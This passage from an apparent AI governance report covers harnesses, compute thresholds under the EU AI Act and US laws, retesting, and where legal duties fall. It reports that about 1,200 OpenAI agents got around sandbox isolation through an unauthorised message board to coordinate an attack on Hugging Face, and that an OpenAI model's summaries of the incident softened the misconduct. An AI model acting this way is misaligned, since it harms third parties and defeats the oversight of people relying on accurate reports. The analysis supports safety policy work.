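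A harness can also supply the one step the model can't do. Suppose a dangerous task has five steps, and the model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first four but never at the fifth. It will score zero on the whole task, no matter how many times the tester runs it. If someone later connects a tool that does the fifth step 90% of the time, the system will complete the task 59% of the time. Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 10% would have given no warning, because the model's score was zero.

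Scoring each step separately would help, because a tester who knows that the model can do four steps out of five can look for tools that do the fifth. But the tester has to know what the steps are, and an attacker might succeed through different ones.

### Combinations of models

Two models can each look safe alone but be dangerous together. Suppose a task has two steps. Model A succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second step 5% of the time, and model B's rates are reversed. Each model completes the whole task 4.5% of the time. A harness that gives each step to the better model completes the task 81% of the time.

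Tests of refusals can have the same problem. A powerful model may refuse a request for a harmful program but write harmless-looking parts of it. A weaker model without safeguards might then be able to combine them. A test that gives the powerful model only the full request will record a refusal and miss that the two models together could produce the program.

Testing every combination isn't practical, since twenty models make 190 pairs even before counting different harnesses. A tester could instead try the new model with a few selected models and tools, such as the best freely downloadable model without safeguards and the best specialised tools in the field. The European Commission's Code lists access to other models as a possible source of risk. Its standard for realistic use would cover known combinations, but the Code doesn't specify a separate test for them. Developers also can't test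 with models that other companies haven't released yet.

### Large groups of agents

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test. They ran in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, but found a way to share messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. They coordinated the attack there over several days.

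*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board.

Testers normally treat each run as a separate sample of what one agent can do. The message board broke that assumption, because an agent could use what hundreds of others had learned. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering a certain trick. If they work separately, about one agent on average will know it. If they share everything, there is a 70% chance that at least one discovers it, and then all 1,200 can know it. Testing a single agent 20 times would almost certainly miss the trick.

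Messages can also affect what agents are willing to do. According to passages quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A tester who sampled that agent would have been reassured. But a test with one agent can't show what agents do after they read messages from others who have already joined, which is more useful to know.

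The incident doesn't prove that the group could do something no single agent could have done with the same total number of tokens. Testing this would require a controlled comparison, but the investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams did no better on average than single agents with the same budget. But an attacker's group isn't limited to a single agent's budget, and neither were the agents in July.

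The investigation had other limits. It covered one week of activity, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to read the records. That model had played a small part in the incident, and the investigators found that some of its summaries made bad behaviour look better than it was. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of tokens, so studying a group of this size is expensive even after the fact.

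A planned test of groups of agents would need at least three versions: one agent with a large budget, many separate agents with the same total budget, and the same number of agents with a shared message board. Comparing the first two would show the effect of splitting up the work, and comparing the last two would show the effect of communication.

### Is a strong test of the model enough?

A developer could reply, with good reason, that a thorough test of the model with a good safety margin covers most of these cases. Nobody can test thousands of systems, but all the systems built on a model share its weights, so one good test informs judgements about all of them. A tester who uses large token budgets, standard tools, compaction and repeated attempts has already included most of what an ordinary attacker would add. Most attackers are also worse at building harnesses than the company that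 made the model.

The reply is strongest when performance improves gradually and the tester can see it level off. It is weakest in three situations. First, the model may lack a single step that a tool or another model could supply, so the dangerous ability appears all at once. Second, scores may still be rising at the largest budget the tester can afford. As prices fall, attackers will then be able to afford budgets that nobody has tested. Third, the danger may come from agents influencing each other, which a better test of one agent doesn't measure.

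A sensible approach would therefore be to test mainly the model and add a smaller number of system tests where these problems are most likely. Hacking is an obvious place to start because attackers can check their results and already have good software tools.

### When to test again

Any result goes out of date as people build better systems, so developers also need a rule for when to repeat the test. They can retest on a schedule, or whenever something important changes.

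| Change | Retesting every six months | Retesting after a change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer raises its own token limit | May come months too late | Can happen before launch |
| A customer adds powerful tools | Helps if the tester knows about the tools | Works only if someone reports them |
| An outsider publishes a better harness | Helps if the tester uses it | Works only if someone is watching for it |
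| Tokens gradually get cheaper | Helps if the tester raises the budget | May never happen, because no single change is large |

If tests run every six months, a change made at a random time goes untested for three months on average. Retesting after every change isn't realistic either, because at the release rate Liu and Han cite, a single popular harness could go through over 360 versions in six months.

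The European Commission's Code combines the two methods. Developers must update their risk assessment when a model gets new tools or more computation, or when its use in other systems changes significantly. If a developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

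Under one exception to the six-month rule, a developer can skip the update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". A better harness from another company doesn't change the model's capabilities if the term covers only the weights, but it may change them a great deal if the term includes what people can do with the model. The Code's other grounds for an update, such as new ways of using the model, should cover this case, but only if the developer notices the harness.

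The Code also requires developers to state in advance what would undermine their case that the model is safe. Specific triggers would work well here. One could be a public result that beats the tester's own best score using the same model on a related task. Such a result shows that the original test missed something, even if the developer has changed nothing. Other triggers could be a fourfold fall in the price of tokens, or the first product that lets large numbers of agents message each other.

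Between full assessments, the Code allows quicker automated tests, and worrying results can lead to a full assessment. These tests need enough tasks to detect a change, since a test with only a few dozen can easily miss a big improvement. If a new harness has already done much better elsewhere, a small test that shows no change is therefore a poor reason to delay a full assessment.

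## What training-compute thresholds count and what they miss

The testing duties in the European Commission's Code of Practice apply only to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the EU AI Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act identifies them mainly by training compute. Training compute is convenient because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, but it stays the same when someone puts the finished model in a better harness.

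### The legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider also has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

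The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate the training compute of some large language models as about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion training tokens therefore comes to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

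A July 2026 amendment postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other major changes by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure, and its final text largely follows California's. Both states took the number from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

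None of these rules counts inference, the computation used to run a model after its release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) likewise observes that the EU Act, the revoked order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory approach do not address it.

### What counts as training

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines list what to include and exclude.

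| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Initial training | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded examples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns from | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |
| Safety tests | No |
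| Experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Running the released model for users | No |

The same computation can count toward a threshold or not, depending on when it happens. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a maths problem and a checker picks the best. The computation behind all 100 answers counts if the developer trains the model on the chosen answer and keeps the data private, but none of it counts if a harness uses the same process to answer a customer after release.

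Whether a training-compute threshold covers combined models depends on how they are combined. If a developer merges the weights of three models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model has a total of at least 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. If a harness passes work between the same three models, each one stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold doesn't apply to any of them.

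The totals are also estimates that only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies fine-tune models that somebody else trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is again training compute, and the modification must use more than a third as much as the original model did. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

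The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same fraction. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it describes no change to the one-third rule, and its 10^23 figure matches the 2025 text.

The one-third threshold is very high. Davidson and colleagues found large gains from fine-tuning that typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so a company could make a model much more capable at some task without becoming a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

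The two rules also leave a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is over the systemic-risk threshold. But the modification used only 22% of the original compute, so under the one-third rule the second company isn't the provider, and the first company didn't make the change. This could happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The fraction is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that the second company is responsible.

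A new harness uses no training compute and doesn't change the model's weights. Building one therefore can't make someone the provider of the model under this rule, however much capability the harness adds, though the builder may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system.

### Ability that adds nothing to the count

The best-known version of the objection comes from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He argues that developers can now improve results by increasing inference compute, so a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. He offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

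effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of initial training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

The exponent of 0.7 is a rough middle value from earlier research, which found that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more training. By this rule, ten times more inference equals about five times more training compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

Ord estimates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform at the level of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. His formula gives a slightly lower exponent, 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Replacing 0.7 with 0.5, the low end of the research range, gives 10^26 FLOP. All three figures are far above the EU threshold.

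The largest multipliers are the least certain. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, and that getting past it takes substantial research. Like AISI, he expects the gains to be greatest where answers are easy to check. A 10,000-fold increase would be too expensive for everyday use, but someone might pay for it on a few important tasks.

Ord was writing when reports suggested that larger training runs were no longer yielding worthwhile gains, and he considered a future in which initial training compute stayed near GPT-4's level while inference compute grew. Training runs have kept growing since then, so the best systems are less likely to be built on models below the threshold, but this doesn't affect his point about what a smaller model can do with more inference.

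*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines, from a legal perspective, how developers could gain ability with less training compute and so avoid the duties. According to Ansari, the paper identifies four routes: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, count fine-tuning and the training behind reused weights toward total training compute, though those routes may still raise ability faster than they raise the total. Extra inference after release does not count toward it.

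AI researcher Sara Hooker argues more broadly, in Ansari's summary, that the link between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Better training methods are one reason the link can shift. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. A newer model below the threshold could then be more dangerous than an older one above it.

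Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, but acknowledge that the correlation between initial training compute and capability has weakened, partly because of inference. Ansari goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability now "empirically false at the frontier". He is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but a threshold only needs training compute to correlate reasonably well with capability.

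### A model just below the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. Someone then puts the model in a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, so the system performs like a model trained with

5 × 3 × 10^24 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

which would be over the line. The count is still 3 × 10^24.

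This arithmetic assumes that the gain applies equally to everything the model does. But a harness with a gain of 5 on programming might have a gain of 1, meaning no improvement, on biology. The programming figure therefore can't be used to judge whether the system is dangerous because of the help it could give with biological weapons. The example also assumes that the two models were trained around the same time with similar methods, and that the developer hasn't already trained the harness's benefit into the weights.

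The comparison also includes the harness only for the smaller model. If the larger model gets the same fivefold gain from the harness, it performs like one trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the smaller system is as far behind as before.

The further a model is below the threshold, the larger the gain it needs. The last column uses Ord's rule to convert each gain into extra inference.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain needed to match 10^25 | Increase in inference, by Ord's rule |
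|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 times | 5.6 times |
| 10^24 | 10 times | 27 times |
| 3 × 10^23 | 33 times | 150 times |
| 10^23 | 100 times | 720 times |

Davidson and colleagues found many gains equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, but only some above 20 times. If those old figures are still roughly right, the 10^25 FLOP threshold is most likely to miss models trained with between 2 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and will sometimes miss models down to 5 × 10^23. For the same models to match one trained at the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the gains would have to be ten times larger than those in the table.

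### The case for a crude filter

Training compute is still the only one of these measures available to a regulator before there is anything to test. Developers plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. A harness may not exist until months after the model's release.

Erben and colleagues list other advantages. Training compute correlates with capability, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost, so the rules apply to companies with the money to comply. These checks may not require access to company secrets, because the firms that rent out the computers could confirm how much compute a developer used. They conclude that other available measures do worse on these points.

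*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, also defends thresholds, but only for a limited purpose. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and argues that regulators should use it to find models worth examining, then use tests and risk assessments to help decide what the developer must do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Pistillo also co-wrote the later paper on loopholes. The two positions are compatible, because a threshold can be a useful filter even if it has loopholes that need closing.

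Heim and Koessler's argument counters much of Ord's. If a harness multiplies every model's effective compute by five, the models' ranking doesn't change. The threshold can still be used to identify the models behind the strongest systems, though it doesn't measure how strong those systems are. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would catch up with one trained with 10^26 only if its harness multiplied effective compute by 33 times as much as the other model's harness did.

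In practice, smaller models sometimes gain more than larger ones and sometimes less. Custom harnesses more than halved a weaker model's disadvantage in Qian and colleagues' tests. But larger models often gained more in Davidson and colleagues' survey, and newer models made better use of large token budgets in AISI's tests. The last two results make it likely that the most capable general systems will continue to use models above the training-compute threshold.

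The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP also seemed about right at first. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 above the EU's threshold in early 2025.

### What still gets through

A filter that finds the strongest general systems can still miss a weaker system that is dangerous. If a harmful task needs only the ability of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the system in the worked example can do it, however far ahead the leading models are. The provider of that system's model has none of the duties that come with systemic risk. This matters most when anyone can download the weights. Providers of free, open-source models below the threshold are also exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, although outsiders can most easily put these models in a new harness.

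Training-compute thresholds also miss narrow systems. The guidelines give the example of a model trained only to play chess, with 10^24 FLOP, and conclude that it isn't a general-purpose model. By the same reasoning, the rules for general-purpose models wouldn't cover AlphaGeometry's language model, which only proposed constructions for geometry problems. Duan and colleagues matched AlphaGeometry's original score without any neural network, so no training threshold would have covered their system. A narrow system for geometry is harmless, but one for finding software faults or designing molecules might not be. In the worst case, a small general model would handle the conversation while specialised programs did the dangerous part.

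Systems that combine several smaller models can also stay below the threshold, as in the example of three models sharing work. A small model that has learned from a much larger one can too, because the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. If training the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the smaller model took 2 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, only the 2 × 10^24 counts. The smaller model gains some of what the parent learned, and its developer avoids a great deal of training.

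If a model is already above the training-compute threshold, a change of harness like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would not affect its legal category. Any response to the new harness would therefore have to come from the duty to keep the risk assessment up to date.

The European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, so the Commission can consider at least part of the surrounding system. But it has to know about the system, and a company that builds a powerful harness for its own use may never publish a score. Designation also applies to the model's provider,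 who may know nothing about the harness.

### Counting inference

Adding inference compute to the training total would make the total mostly a measure of how popular a model is.

Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, roughly 10^11 FLOP per token for the model with 50 billion weights. One long hacking attempt with 50 million tokens would use only about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/600,000 of the model's training compute. Bringing the total from 3 × 10^24 to the 10^25 threshold would take 1.4 million such attempts. A chatbot built on the same model could reach the threshold by writing 200 million ordinary answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, for just under a year, without becoming any more capable.

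Counting the inference used per task, with a weight such as Ord's 0.7, would be closer to what matters. But the user often chooses that amount after release, so the same model would be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord objects that the present thresholds aim to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses, and that a threshold including inference would have to regulate both. Rules about use may be worth having, but they need controls at the point of use rather than an addition to the reported training compute.

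### A lower line for models that use inference well

As a compromise, Ord suggests that the rules could cover all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that were trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. Before release, developers would know how much training compute they had used and whether they had trained the model this way. These rules would probably cover the model in the worked example.

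In 2025 the second condition would have separated a few reasoning models from the rest. It would separate fewer now that training models to reason at length is standard practice. For new language models, the proposal might do little more than lower the threshold to 10^24. That would cover many more developers, including some with much less money. Ord himself worries about the added complexity and the loss of bright lines.

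A condition based on measured performance would be clearer than one based on the developer's intent. A regulator could require scores on the same tasks with a small token budget and with one 20 times larger, and apply the lower training-compute threshold only if the score rose by more than a set amount. This test would still miss abilities that depend on a special tool or another model.

### Capability triggers

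Regulators could also base duties on what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds based on compute, capability and risk, and argues that they can't replace one another because each has a different function. Training compute is the furthest removed from harm, so the paper says it shouldn't be used to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

A capability threshold can account for a better harness if the testers use one. But it has all the problems of safety testing, such as small token budgets and harnesses that nobody has built yet. It also applies later than a compute threshold, since a developer can't test a model before training it. The two therefore work best in sequence, where compute determines which models must go through expensive tests and what happens next depends on the results.

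This sequence is weak because a model below the compute threshold never reaches the capability test. In the EU, a provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission strongly advises the provider to include any information that bears on the model's capabilities, such as expected tool use and context length. A provider whose model is slightly below the threshold doesn't need to make this argument, so it has no occasion to send those details, even though they might show that the model is more capable than its training compute suggests.

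A short test for models slightly below the threshold would help. For example, providers of general-purpose models between 2 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP could run a standard set of tasks in a good public harness, with a generous token budget. A high score would lead to a full assessment. The lower limit is a fifth of the threshold, so the test would cover harnesses with a gain of 5, as in the worked example. It would take much less work than applying every systemic-risk duty to these models, but it wouldn't catch narrow systems or unpublished harnesses.

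### Revising the number

The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops, and Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, but it is less clear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered.

If the aim is to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as developers use more compute. Otherwise it will eventually cover dozens of models that are no longer close to the best. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports this reading because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission says the level isn't fixed.

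A compute threshold meant to catch every model that could help with a particular harm has to fall over time. If, as assumed earlier, better training methods cut the necessary compute by two-thirds a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. Accounting for a harness whose gain is equivalent to five times the training compute would lower it to 2.2 × 10^23. That is close to the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the systemic-risk rules would cover nearly every general-purpose model.

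A training-compute threshold that rises over time makes sense for identifying the leading developers, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Dangers that stay the same as the threshold rises need a capability test that also covers models below it. The test's pass mark should be tied to the harm, and its harness should be updated as better ones appear.

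## Rules for models, systems and the companies behind them

Thresholds and tests identify the models that need attention, but someone then has to act on the results. A law can give that job to the model's developer, the firm that builds a system around it, a large AI company as a whole, or whoever runs the model when a request comes in.

A duty does little good if the people who bear it can't learn of the danger or act on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI supply chains spread knowledge and control across several firms. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular job are often smaller and less technically skilled. The final user knows the job best but may never hear about a fault found earlier in the chain. Some faults appear only when parts from different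 firms run together, so no firm could have reported them beforehand.

| A rule can attach to | Who bears the duty | What they can know and change | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Training, weights, test results, the decision to release | Later harnesses, unexpected uses, combinations with other models |
| The system | The firm that builds it and the organisation that uses it | Tools, permissions, prompts, the place where it works | Faults in the weights, systems that their builders keep secret |
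| The company | A large AI developer | Security, staff, its own use of AI, all its models together | Small firms that build on other companies' models |
| The act of running the model | Whoever hosts it | Accounts, requests, outputs, computation used | Copies on private computers, harmful work split into innocent-looking requests |

### The EU's two layers

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which puts duties on their developers, and another for AI systems, which sorts them by use. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

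An agent usually involves both a model and a system. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another firm's model, the law regulates the model and the system separately, and different companies may be responsible for them. The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". How it applies to an agent depends on the field the agent works in, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights it affects.

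An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. An agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. A coding agent also falls under the transparency rules, and under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into digital products. All three agents could use the same model and nearly the same harness.

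Classifying AI systems by use makes sense for hiring and credit, where the harm comes from the decision, but it works badly for abilities that a harness adds. If a new harness makes a coding agent much better at breaking into networks, the developer may not realise that its risk assessment is out of date, because the weights haven't changed. The agent doesn't become high-risk either, because hacking isn't one of the eight listed areas.

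*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code of Practice for model developers requires extensive precautions against it. Model developers therefore have most of the responsibility for a danger that another firm's software may have created.

The timetable widens the imbalance. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The EU can therefore enforce its rules for models at least 16 months before its main rules for high-risk systems.

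### One agent and three firms

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software firm builds an office agent on it, and a retailer uses that agent to rank job applicants.

The developer is responsible for the duties that apply to the model, which include giving the software firm information about it. The software firm is the provider of the system. The retailer is normally the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

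Whether the office agent is high-risk from the start depends on how the software firm describes it. In draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise, the Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and rules out high-risk uses in all its materials, including the instructions and contracts. One disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials suggest that people could use the agent for hiring.

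If the software firm excludes hiring everywhere and the retailer uses the agent for hiring anyway, the retailer has changed the system's purpose. Under Article 25(2) of the Act, as amended in 2026, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm must supply technical documents, describe known failures, and give the retailer access for testing.

But the software firm doesn't have this duty to help if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The wording that keeps its own product out of the high-risk class may therefore also free it from helping the retailer. The retailer then has the provider's duties but knows the least about how the agent works. This doesn't help the applicants, though it may be fair to a software firm whose customer ignored its instructions.

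The same problem gets harder when the retailer links several products, such as an agent that reads applications, another that interviews people by chat and a third that compares the results. Each supplier could truthfully say that its product doesn't decide whom to hire. The retailer would probably be responsible for the combination by the logic of Article 25(2), because it chose the purpose. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, but also give each supplier duties based on what it contributed, knew and could have prevented.

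An agent can also change after its assessment. Many harnesses save notes from earlier tasks and put them in later prompts. If the hiring agent records that a manager preferred applicants from one university, its rankings in June may differ from those an assessor checked in January, even though the weights and code are the same. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace such changes. They advise providers to start with a complete list of what the agent does, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

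Even a stable agent can behave very differently in a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiments in which Claude ran an office vending machine. In Anthropic's own offices, the business improved a lot with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing at Anthropic would not have revealed how the newspaper's staff would treat it. The organisation that deploys an agent therefore has to share the duty to check it.

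### Is safety a property of the model?

If an agent's behaviour depends so much on its setting, it may seem pointless to ask whether a model is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from March 2024, take nearly that position. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on what someone does with it.
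2. The model can't tell, because people who plan harm can leave out the incriminating details.
3. A model can therefore prevent misuse only by also refusing many harmless requests.
4. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to click a link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline. The web page behind the link makes it malicious, and the model never receives that page. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless for ordinary office work, whereas email scanners can block dangerous links whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

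Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts several of their points but rejects the general conclusion. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements against either approach are unhelpful.

#### Does harm depend on use?

Whether an output is harmful usually depends on how it is used. Even an accurate news summary can become disinformation if someone adds misleading context. But Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as copyrighted text that a model has memorised, and sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They think it is important to make models refuse to produce such images. Their title therefore overstates their claim, and they agree with O'Keefe about these outputs.

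#### Does the model lack the context?

A chatbot that writes one email lacks the context to tell whether the email is for phishing, but an agent that researches the victim, writes the email, builds the fake login page and uses the stolen password has plenty of evidence in its context window. An attacker can still divide the work among several agents so that none of them has enough context to recognize the attack, but that takes more effort and gives the plan more places to fail. The claim that models lack the context to recognize misuse is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, though it isn't false.

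*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying the missing context by checking users' identities or institutions, which are harder to fake than a story in a prompt. A service could then answer a question from a known virology laboratory and refuse the same question from an anonymous account. This is a good reply to the pessimism about context, but the check happens outside the model's weights, so it supports the view that the main defences belong outside the model.

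#### Does refusing cost too much?

Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on what the model refuses. In a note to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, because users lose much less than they would if the model refused to write emails. They are in effect judging each kind of request separately, which is very close to O'Keefe's position.

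They are less flexible about biology. They argue that the only way to be sure a model couldn't help a bioterrorist is to make it refuse all bioengineering. But a safeguard can be worth having without giving certainty. If a model refuses a few of the most dangerous steps, an attacker has to find help with those steps elsewhere, while most biologists never notice. The main disagreement is over whether a safeguard has to prevent misuse completely, which model safeguards nearly always fail to do, or only reduce it without excessive drawbacks, which some of them achieve.

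#### Do the main defences belong outside the model?

The case holds for phishing but is weaker where outside defences are slow and expensive. An email scanner can block a new attack within minutes, but nobody can make and distribute a vaccine that fast.

It is weaker still when nobody misused anything, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that dangerous tendencies such as deceiving people would probably arise in training, and that users can rarely detect or correct them. The developer has the best chance of doing either. Harnesses still matter, since Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, found that changing them made some models much less likely to carry out unsafe requests but barely affected others.

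O'Keefe's general rule is therefore better, because the right place to intervene depends on the danger. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that changing a model's weights won't prevent the most common kind of misuse, in which each request looks innocent.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a useful test of the two positions because they are the same model released with different safeguards, which are stricter in Fable.

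A rule about models treats two systems built on the same model as the same thing. They have the same training compute, and they get the same result when tested with their safeguards switched off. This is the right approach to theft, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards.

A rule about systems treats Fable and Mythos as two separate systems, like Harding and Sharadin's model with and without a filter. Fable may be unable to do things that Mythos can do, and a customer who asks whether a product is safe needs an answer about that product.

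Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the weights can't explain their difference in risk, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the two versions exist because of what those weights can do. A model that couldn't write an attack program wouldn't need a filter for attack programs, and only tests of the model can show how strong the filter has to be. Both points support O'Keefe.

The pair also shows why a rule needs to cover changes to safeguards. Anthropic could make Fable behave more like Mythos by changing some software, without any training. A law that requires a new assessment only for a new model would not cover such a change, but treating every filter adjustment as a new release would create too much paperwork for the company and the regulator.

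According to thezvi's *AI #132 Part 2*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that differences in capability would depend less on the core models and more on which versions have safety restrictions and how much inference compute and scaffolding they get. If he is right, it will become harder to tell from a model's name what a particular customer can do with it.

### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules for the most advanced AI to apply mainly to large developers as companies, and less to models and uses. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

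One argument for supervising AI companies rests on a comparison between banks and drug makers. A regulator can approve a drug once, because a pill already on the shelf doesn't usually become more dangerous when its maker gets careless. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI service is more like a bank's products, because the company keeps changing the models, safeguards and software behind it, and attackers keep finding new ways in.

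Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish the committee responsible for raising objections. Others come from combinations of systems inside the company, such as a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. A rule that covers only the stronger model would not address the risk from combining the two.

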